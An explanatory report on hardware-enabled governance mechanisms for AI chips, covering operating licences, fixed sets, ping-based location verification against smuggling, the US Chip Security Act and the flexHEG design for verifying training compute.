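# Hardware-enabled governance mechanisms for AI chips as a field of research and work

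## What hardware-enabled mechanisms are, and the two 2024 reports behind them

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are security features in AI chips, or in the equipment around them, that verify or enforce rules about where the chips are and how they operate. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor specialised for the calculations that train and run AI models; Nvidia's H100 is the usual example in the literature. One mechanism might let a company prove to a regulator how much computation a training run used, while another might stop a smuggled chip from working once its permission to operate expires. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from two January 2024 reports, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the other from RAND, a US research organisation. Most of the designs are still proposals, although they rely heavily on features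 that chips already have.

### Why governments look at chips

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it across a border in minutes, but chips must be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) gives the usual case for governing AI through computing power. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can restrict who buys the best chips. It is also quantifiable, because one can count the floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, in a training run and use the total as a rough proxy for how capable the model will be.

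The industry's structure also helps, because a few companies dominate it. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC fabricates them, and ASML and some others build the manufacturing equipment, mostly in countries allied with the United States. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. A rule aimed at them could therefore leave phones, cars and laptops almost unaffected.

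Chip security became a policy question through export controls. In October 2022 and again in October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs such controls, restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. These controls act at the point of sale. Ansari lists the assumptions behind them about what happens afterwards: that officials can tell who is using a chip and for what, that they can spot chips passing through third countries, and that they can stop a barred buyer from renting the same computing power from a cloud company or combining weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that the controls therefore have to be very broad to work, which costs American firms business and risks alienating partner countries, and that smuggling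 was happening anyway. By then, BIS had asked for proposals for technical mechanisms that might help.

Reporting rules have a similar gap. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Both relied on figures from developers and provided no independent technical way to check them.

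### The parts, and where people already use them

Nearly all the proposed mechanisms rely on digital signatures. A signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message.

Firmware is the low-level code that runs a device's components, and the manufacturer usually signs it. A device with secure boot checks that signature every time it starts and won't run code that fails the check. On-chip security also keeps unauthorised applications off iPhones. Secure boot alone doesn't stop an attacker from loading an old version of the firmware that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a version counter that can only go up. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists both features.

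A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. In remote attestation, a chip sends a distant party a signed statement that proves what the chip is and what software it runs. The chip signs the statement with its own private key, and the other party checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer keeps on file. Google uses on-chip features to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Many multiplayer games now rely on the Trusted Platform Module, a device in the player's computer, to prevent cheating.

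Games are probably the closest analogy among these uses. Chip security has mostly protected a machine's user against outsiders who want to steal secrets or take control, but a games company has to rely on a machine held by someone who may want to cheat. A regulator relying on a HEM would be in the same position, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, except that the person with physical access to the chip might work for a government.

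### The CNAS report: verification and operating licences

Aarne, Fist and Withers call their designs "on-chip governance mechanisms" and intend them for verification and enforcement. In verification, a chip's user makes a claim about what the chip has been doing, such as how much computation a training run took or which dataset it used, and another party can check the claim. A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes this possible without the user handing over the data itself. Enforcement uses an operating licence, a signed, renewable permission without which the chip stops or slows down. This is useful when an owner turns out to have acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement or refuses a legally required check.

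A hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip would do both jobs. The module would check that the chip has valid, current firmware and software and, where the rules require one, a current licence. If not, it would block the chip from operating. This would be useful when somebody finds a flaw in the firmware, because owners would have to install the repaired version.

CNAS is frank that the commercial versions of these technologies were never meant to withstand a well-resourced attacker holding the hardware. How much more protection they need depends on who the attacker is, and the report distinguishes three settings:

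- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery.
- In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care who finds out.

An established cloud company reporting to its own government presumably belongs in the first setting. CNAS gives exports of controlled chips to China as its example of a more adversarial environment.

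The proposed rollout follows the same progression. Firmware updates would come first, adding an early operating licence to chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. Next would come tamper-evident hardware, which shows lasting marks if someone interferes with it. This could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later generations of chips would move towards full tamper-proofing, making inspections less important. Throughout, someone would also have to track who owns the chips.

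CNAS estimated that all this would take leading firms between 18 months and 4 years, with physical security as the main difficulty. Ansari, drawing on the same team's work, adds four years before enough of the chips in use have the features. If the firms had started the day the CNAS report came out, coverage would become widespread between the middle of 2029 and the start of 2032. In an April 2026 survey, Ansari still lists on-chip metering of computation, which many licensing designs need, among the ideas that are plausible but lack a working prototype. Ansari also warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, which makes the approach practical, may not last much longer than the development work.

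Chip companies have little reason to do any of this unprompted. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department offer "advance export market commitments", or promises about future access to foreign markets, to firms that build in a specified set of features. This would cost the government nothing, and chip firms lose enough revenue to export controls that the offer would be attractive.

### RAND's working paper and offline licensing

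RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues, starts from export law. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions that could exempt items from export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, which cover advanced AI chips. A manufacturer that built the right mechanism into a chip might then be able to sell it where it otherwise could not. According to the abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper first covers the export-control objectives that HEMs could support, then the threats they might face, the routes an attacker could take, and the protections against each. It then develops two designs, offline licensing and the fixed set.

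Offline licensing is RAND's version of the operating licence. It consists of a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip when no valid licence is present. The meter could count elapsed time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory. According to Ansari, the RAND team noted that the H100 already has counters for many of these quantities, so a designer could add logic that sets a maximum for each. Ansari considers this the cheapest and weakest option, because engineers built those counters for debugging and firmware can access them.

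*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), published three months after the RAND paper, gives the fullest description of how a licence would work.

1. The owner collects the identification numbers of the chips and applies to a regulator. Email would do, which is why the scheme also suits chips with no internet connection.
2. If the regulator approves, it uses its private key to sign a small file for each chip. The file names the chip, gives the licence a number and states an allowance.
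3. When the chip starts, secure boot first confirms that the firmware is genuine. The firmware then checks that the licence names this chip, that its number is higher than that of any licence used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. That key sits inside the signed firmware, where the owner cannot swap it for another.
4. If a check fails, the chip reports an error and computes nothing. If all of them pass, it records the licence number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
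5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. Owners could load several in advance to avoid interruptions.

If a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a regulator wants to license it for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), the licence has to allow about 2.6 × 10^21 operations. A chip that averaged 40% of that speed would take 75 days to use up the allowance. Licensing could also reveal the scale of a training run, because a run of 10^26 operations would use up roughly 39,000 such licences.

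Petrie prefers to count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, rather than operations. The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last a little under six days (500,000 seconds) at an assumed two billion cycles a second. A licence for 10^15 operations would last the chip above only one second, because a modern AI chip does a great many operations in each cycle. Cycles track time in use more closely than operations do, all AI chips can count them, and a chip with several clocks can compare the clocks for signs of tampering. Cycles are a blunt measure, but the aim is only to switch chips on or off.

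Most attacks on such a scheme have a fairly standard defence. Secure boot and rollback protection stop a chip from running altered or outdated firmware. Tying each licence to a chip's unique number prevents it from being used on thousands of chips. Owners might hoard licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, so the regulator can require attested proof that the old ones are used up before it signs more. Theft of the regulator's private key would be much worse, because the thief could create licences at will. To guard against this, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from two-thirds of an approved group.

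Preventing the reuse of old licences is awkward because the chip needs a record of used licences that its owner cannot rewrite. The natural place for this record is the one-way electronic fuses that already store the minimum firmware version. Petrie guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of bits to spare there. If it has 100 and each licence uses one, six-day licences would run out in just under 20 months and 30-day licences in a little over eight years. But a stolen chip could keep running for longer on a 30-day licence. In the simplest version of the design, the chip also loses whatever remains on its licence when the power goes off, so operators whose machines restart often would waste much of a large allowance.

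Petrie thought a firmware-only version could reach new and existing chips within about a year, with a proof of concept in three months, but it would remain open to physical attack. He argued for going ahead anyway because, as the RAND team had also said, the most worrying attacks are those that somebody can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips, and delicate work on each chip's circuitry is hard to repeat.

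### The fixed set

RAND's other design, the fixed set, limits a chip's networking but not its computing. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results over very fast links. In a fixed set, the manufacturer assembles AI chips into a pod, and each chip has fast links to the others in its pod but only slow connections to anything outside. A customer can run models and train modest ones, but joining many pods into a large training cluster becomes impractical. The chips check for changed firmware or additional chips, and shut down if they find either.

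An advantage of this design is that no regulator has to keep issuing anything. But chips in big clusters fail fairly often, and O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of a broken chip as an unsolved problem. They also describe an alternative with an adjustable cap, in which each chip verifies the identity of every chip it connects to and a trusted authority can raise or lower the permitted number. This is more flexible, but attackers could also try to forge the instruction to raise the cap.

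The more serious weakness is that an attacker has to defeat only a few devices, whereas defeating offline licensing requires breaking every chip. Separate pods can each train on part of the data and periodically average their results, and a few compromised devices could carry those averages between pods that are supposed to be isolated. Owners might also route data through each server's ordinary processor, though this would be slower. Methods for training over slow connections are improving, and O'Gara and colleagues expect them to weaken networking limits more than licensing.

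One response is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and ration the keys. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its link to the server's main processor. The faster links between chips would probably need it too. Chip designers have a commercial reason to add it, since it would also protect valuable models from theft.

### The comparison with digital rights management

After reading both reports, the security researcher Chris Rohlf wrote in April 2024 that HEMs are very similar to digital rights management (DRM) in design, enforcement and implementation (Rohlf 2024). Film, music and software companies use DRM to control what customers do with copies they have paid for. The similarity is a worry because, if every chip has the same programming error in its licensing code, an attacker who finds it once can unlock all of them. To prevent this, the effort an attack takes has to rise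 at least in proportion to the number of chips, for instance because each holds a unique key that takes custom equipment to extract.

CNAS cited Apple's hardware as evidence that on-chip security can withstand attack. Rohlf accepts that the iPhone's protected processor has largely done so, but expects a state trying to evade export controls to spend far more than anyone spends on unlocking phones. Security flaws would also be harder to fix with the chips in the adversary's possession. CNAS's security module would partly address this by blocking chips with out-of-date firmware, but only while the module itself remains secure. Rohlf also objects that unless every sufficiently powerful chip has the mechanism, buyers will turn to those that lack it.

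DRM also has a reputation for working against the person who owns the device. CNAS replies that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. Under verification, users can prove claims about their own work without revealing sensitive data, and the licence is a known condition of using the chip, much like a product key for software. This answers the charge of spying reasonably well, but it does less for a foreign buyer, who would still depend on a key that someone else holds and could stop using. Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The draft US chip security bill that CSIS discusses does not mandate kill switches and would prohibit features that disable a chip without due process.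 Verification fits within that wording, but an operating licence might not, depending on what counts as due process.

### From two designs to twenty

A mechanism is probably easier to build if its task is narrower. Petrie compares a licence that only switches a chip on or off with Nvidia's 2021 restriction on cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips. Nvidia's restriction had to distinguish mining from other work, which the licence would not need to do. Longview Philanthropy's call for research proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, cites the mining limit and the iPhone's restrictions on applications as familiar precedents.

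Policy writers meanwhile used the RAND designs in their own proposals. CNAS (2024) returned to the subject that December and urged the Commerce Department to define a set of features that would exempt exported chips from new restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes tightening controls only on less secure chips, and includes fixed sets and offline licensing among the ways to qualify as secure. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ramiah and colleagues make a more ambitious proposal for licences metered in FLOP, which would let governments or an international body halt large training runs worldwide by declining to renew them.

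The list of mechanisms has also grown. O'Gara and colleagues describe four, drawing on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Offline licensing is still on the list. The second mechanism is verifying how many chips a cluster contains and, if necessary, limiting the number; the fixed set is now one way to do this. The other two are location verification and verifiable training and inference, which covers signed measurements of how much computation a job used, tests for whether it was AI work, and proof that a developer ran particular safety evaluations. Their definition of a HEM includes network cards and switches, as well as features that need only a software update. They include the software features because manufacturers ship more chips without the mechanisms every month, and those chips are harder to govern, so anything that works on existing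 hardware is especially valuable.

In April 2026 Ansari listed 20 mechanisms. Some require no change to a chip, such as cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on customers and the metering of a building's electricity, and most of these are ready or nearly ready. The mechanisms an international treaty would most need, including on-chip metering and enforcement built into the hardware, are the least mature.

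## Checking where an exported chip is

Location verification requires much less of a chip than an operating licence does. The chip has to prove roughly where it is, and it keeps working whatever the result. Location verification is also probably the mechanism closest to becoming law in the United States, mainly because of chip smuggling.

### How much smuggling there is

In an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, gives two reasons why AI chips are easy to smuggle. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so American law enforcement finds it much harder to spot or stop a diverted shipment. The chips also tend to pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach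 a user, and they can be diverted at any of these sales. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer for *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* how chips are typically smuggled. A shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

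Nobody knows how much AI computing power has been smuggled to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.) The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations have already documented nearly 300,000, close to the bottom of the range, so most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling goes undetected. The total would be about 600,000 if half goes undetected, and about 3 million, nearly double the top of Epoch's range, if nine-tenths does. Tavenner cites another estimate of over 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone, but it counts chips rather than computing power, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

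To find these chips, BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to buyers abroad. It has a small budget and outdated technology, according to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and even the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This may catch a few suspicious shipments, but it would be hard to do for every chip.

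### Timing a signal to the chip and back

Ping-based location verification uses the fact that signals take time to travel. It works as follows:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge: a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, as in remote attestation. Because the number is new, nobody can have prepared the reply in advance.
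4. The server multiplies the round-trip time by the speed of the signal and halves the result, because the signal went there and back. This gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be: *d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km a second. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km away. It cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 km from Singapore, because a signal in fibre would need at least 45 milliseconds to get there and back.

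A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A reply after 60 milliseconds means the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km, which includes Beijing, but a chip in the next building could reply just as slowly over a congested connection. The server can reduce the effect of congestion by sending many challenges and keeping only the fastest reply. The owner can also add delay on purpose, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner than physics allows, so the method is good at proving that a chip is near a server and poor at proving that it is far away. This suits export controls reasonably well, since an honest owner wants to prove that the chip is somewhere permitted.

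Setting *v* below 200,000 km a second gives a tighter estimate and better reflects ordinary internet traffic, which covers ground more slowly because cables wind and routers add delays. But IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study that did much to start this line of work, warns that an adversary could defeat such an estimate with dark fibre, meaning private cable without the usual congestion and routing. A chip in Beijing with a direct line to Singapore might reply in 45 milliseconds, and a regulator that assumed 100,000 km a second would wrongly place it within 2,250 km of Singapore.

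The strict bound uses the speed of light in a vacuum, roughly 300,000 km a second, because no signal can travel faster than that. The speed of light in fibre is too low for this purpose, since radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast. With the strict bound, the 10-millisecond reply places the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore, which still rules out Beijing. The check is harder near a border. To rule out China for a data centre 150 km away from it, the reply would have to arrive within one millisecond, even with the landmark next door.

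This check assumes that the key exists only inside the chip. If the owner extracts it, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer the challenges while the chip runs in Shenzhen. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. The proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Until such a method works at scale, the check depends on how well the chip is protected against physical attack.

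### From the IAPS study to CSET's comparison

The IAPS study compared three ways to establish a chip's location, and the two most precise were also the least secure. GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals, and real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wifi routers are accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in most cities, but rely on infrastructure that is easy to manipulate. Timing locates a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km, but IAPS still preferred it because knowing which country a chip is in is often enough.

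IAPS also thought that verifying that a chip is not in a restricted country looked feasible soon with software alone, but that finding any chip anywhere in the world, when its owner is trying to hide it, still needed a lot of work. A central register of chips would help, because regulators would know which chips should be responding to checks. If a registered chip stops responding, or its usual response time suddenly changes, investigators know which chip to look into. In June 2025, CNAS (2025) likewise recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China.

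The cost estimates are not very consistent. IAPS estimated that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is that it would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Even the higher figure is small compared with the trade the scheme would protect. Export figures in a paper from rebuilding.tech imply that one H100 also costs about $25,000, so the servers would cost as much each year as a few hundred chips. Some of the new servers may be unnecessary, because a demonstration on H100s used servers that Google already rents out.

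By October 2026 CSET had compared the timing method with alternatives. Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen reviewed five categories of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes GPS, network-based methods and pings. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods were all insufficiently secure, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. CSET recommends that BIS start by letting companies use any method that meets the criteria.

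To choose between pings and inspections, the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This is perhaps not surprising, since one more ping costs almost nothing and one more inspection means sending somebody to a data centre. But an inspector can follow up when a chip fails its check, and CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

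Feldgoise also says that pings have serious limitations. They give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they do not stop it, and Feldgoise calls the amount of smuggling that the extra cost would deter "unknowable". A chip must also be switched on and connected to respond. Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, while they are still boxed, so the first sign of trouble may be a chip that never responds. A chip could also fail to respond because it is broken or in storage.

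A chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case. The article concludes that tracking isn't feasible at scale, which seems too strong for a periodic check of which country a chip is in, but its objection about remote use is harder to answer.

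### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. American Compass, a think tank that supports the bill, reported the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote.

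The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism", a term that covers much more than pings. Huizenga set out the options in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the bill offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company or another body the Commerce Department considers reliable, provided that it keeps secure control of them;
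- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server;
- anything else that the department decides can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's March 2026 version of the bill gives the Commerce Department a year to require the mechanisms, up from 180 days in the May 2025 version. The department would also have a year, instead of 180 days, to make companies report chips that fail their checks or show signs of tampering. An assessment of stronger mechanisms would be due after two years, and the department could then take two more to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones until the end of 2030.

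Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the word "periodic". An owner who knows when auditors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand, so at least some inspections should be unannounced. The bill would allow unannounced inspections but would not require them.

Huizenga's June text is softer than the committee's March version in two places. The March version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires it only as far as is consistent with the recommendations of a Commerce Department report due within 210 days. Under the June text, the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks, where the March version had "includes". The June text also allows the department to waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a feature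 that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or any physical change to the hardware, so for now its location checks fall well short of an operating licence.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip measures into the defence bill (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress almost always passes this bill, so a place in the final text matters more than a separate vote. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire (2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures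 for Defense Bill*). Negotiators had still not settled whether to include the measures in the final bill.

### What Nvidia can already do

The chip industry has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

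Foster gives a different account of what Nvidia says in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays an interview, published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, in which Foster recalled the company's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." He added that Nvidia "never put anything in writing", and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one side's recollection of private talks, and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, but his account fits the technical evidence. James Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows that the necessary key is already in its processors, and the H100 demonstration suggests that the method works. "Untested" is a fairer complaint than "infeasible", since the demonstration doesn't show that the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips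 whose owners may be trying to cheat. It is hard to defend calling the bill as a whole infeasible, because a company could also comply through audits.

Nvidia already sells some of the technology needed to locate chips. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The software would not prevent smuggling by itself, because a smuggler has no reason to use it or share the results. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip.

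### Trust abroad

Foreign customers may not want chips that report their location to someone else. The usual example is the H20 dispute that CSIS describes, in which Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches or back doors and argued that both were a bad idea. Checking location by timing a ping requires neither, but according to Transformer, the American debate about tracking seems to have fed suspicion of Nvidia's chips. If customers stop trusting its products, it may not matter much to Nvidia that location checks are different from kill switches and back doors. Nvidia could legally sell the H20 in China at the time, as Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* notes, so the worry extends well beyond smugglers. If enough buyers share it, Huawei and other Chinese suppliers would gain customers, though their chips are still well behind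 Nvidia's.

The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that data-centre operators already record every chip's power use and temperature, which can reveal more about a customer's work than a rough location does. It also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Huizenga's June text weakens that assurance because it would let the Commerce Department verify locations itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

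Supporters have a better argument, which is that buyers might get something in return. If owners can prove that their chips have stayed where they should, the United States has less need for broad restrictions on whole countries. An earlier BIS rule offers some precedent. According to rebuilding.tech, certain foreign buyers could get a general authorisation under it only if they could verify that chips had not left the intended country, and the rule listed delay-based checks as one way to do so. A company in Malaysia or the Gulf might well accept a regular ping in exchange for faster access to the best chips. The June text would make verification compulsory within a year, but it does not guarantee buyers anything in return. It would only have the Commerce Department submit any recommendations it has for easing export controls.

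## Checking what a chip computes: the flexHEG design

An inspector who knows which country a chip is in still doesn't know what the chip is computing. Export controls can work to some extent without that knowledge, but an agreement between rival governments to limit AI training could not. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that the political feasibility of such agreements can depend on whether states can verify them.

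Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are a proposed way to check a chip's work locally, against rules that the agreed parties can change later. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) commissioned a three-part report on the idea, dated April 2025. James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple wrote the overview, and Petrie and Aarne wrote the other two parts, on engineering and international security.

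### Proof without disclosure

Suppose two governments agree not to train any model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and each wants proof that the other is complying. Letting the other side's inspectors see the code, logs and models would provide that proof, but it would also give a competitor the methods it most wants. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this much transparency could speed up the AI race by spreading the technology.

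Under the flexHEG proposal, a device whose design anyone can examine would look at everything and report only whether each side had complied. A neutral inspector could do the same job, but it would be very hard to find one that all the major powers trusted. Petrie and colleagues concede that simpler methods might make flexHEGs unnecessary if the main states trusted each other enough.

### The guarantee processor, the enclosure and the interlock

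The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose processor that monitors how the AI chip is used and checks this against the rules. It could read the data and instructions going in and out, parts of the chip's memory, its performance counters and its power use. Using several of these makes cheating harder, because the false readings would all have to agree. If a job meets a rule, the processor signs a statement saying so, without revealing the job's details. It could also block a job that breaks a rule, if whoever controls the rules has set it up that way.

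In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor powerful enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100. One unit is about 0.5% of the chip's capacity. The guarantee processor could then recompute random samples of the chip's results and check whether they match.

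A secure enclosure protects the AI chip and the guarantee processor from physical tampering. It might surround one chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack.

An owner could probably feed false readings to a guarantee processor that only monitored the chip from outside its data path. The interlock is meant to prevent this. It is a component on the data path, so everything entering or leaving the chip passes through it, and the guarantee processor doesn't have to rely on the chip's internal workings. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take the equivalent of 3% of its computing power, compared with 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network. Ansari still considers it an open question how much routing a chip's traffic this way would reduce its overall performance.

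The quickest way to build an interlock may be to replace or reprogram the network card, which links the chips to the rest of the data centre. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers. But in Nvidia's newer systems, the 72 chips in a rack exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. An interlock on the card could monitor what enters and leaves the rack but not most of what happens inside, so any count would probably have to treat the rack as a single unit.

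Rules will go out of date, so the guarantee processor has to accept new ones. It would accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it, for instance four governments out of five. Minor changes could need fewer signatures, and an update could change who has to sign the next one. If the chip is used only for verification, owners can install updates when they like, because each signed statement shows which rules it refers to. Enforcement is harder, because an owner could avoid a stricter rule by not installing the update. Petrie and Aarne would tie updates to an operating licence that specifies the oldest version allowed, and the chip would stop working if its version were older than that.

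### Counting the FLOP in a training run

The reports' most detailed example is a count of all the computation that went into a model. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares a map of the cluster, showing which chips will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list. It can use a local table or ask an outside authority, which could also approve or reject the connections.
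3. Each guarantee processor creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends it, encrypted, to the approved recipients. No other device can read what follows.
4. The operator switches every AI chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each interlock gives itself a new identification number and sets its count to zero.
5. As a chip works, its interlock counts the FLOP. Whenever the chip sends data, the interlock attaches a log of every chip that could have contributed to that data, with a count for each.
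6. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.
7. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a signed certificate goes with it. This can contain the full log or only a statement that the total was below a limit.

Keeping a separate count for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would send back a total of 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000. A would then add its 2,000 again and get 5,000. The log has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000.

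At an effective 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The log for a cluster that size would take up around 3 megabytes, which is small next to the gigabytes that chips routinely exchange. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full record of every operation would take up about a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips, which comes to 2.5 million gigabytes over 29 days.

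A developer who wants to prove that it did not train a model above the limit needs records that account for the time of all its chips, because a run of 10^26 FLOP could fit in one unexplained month on 100,000 of them.

The count is reliable only if the interlock can measure its own chip's work accurately, whether from performance counters, the code or power use. A developer could also evade the limit by stopping a run just below it, taking the partly trained model out and bringing it back disguised as ordinary training data. One defence is to have auditors vouch for incoming data. Another is to delay large amounts of unexplained data, perhaps by three months. To reach 10^27 FLOP, a developer would then need ten runs with nine delays between them. On the example cluster, this would stretch a job of nine and a half months to about three years.

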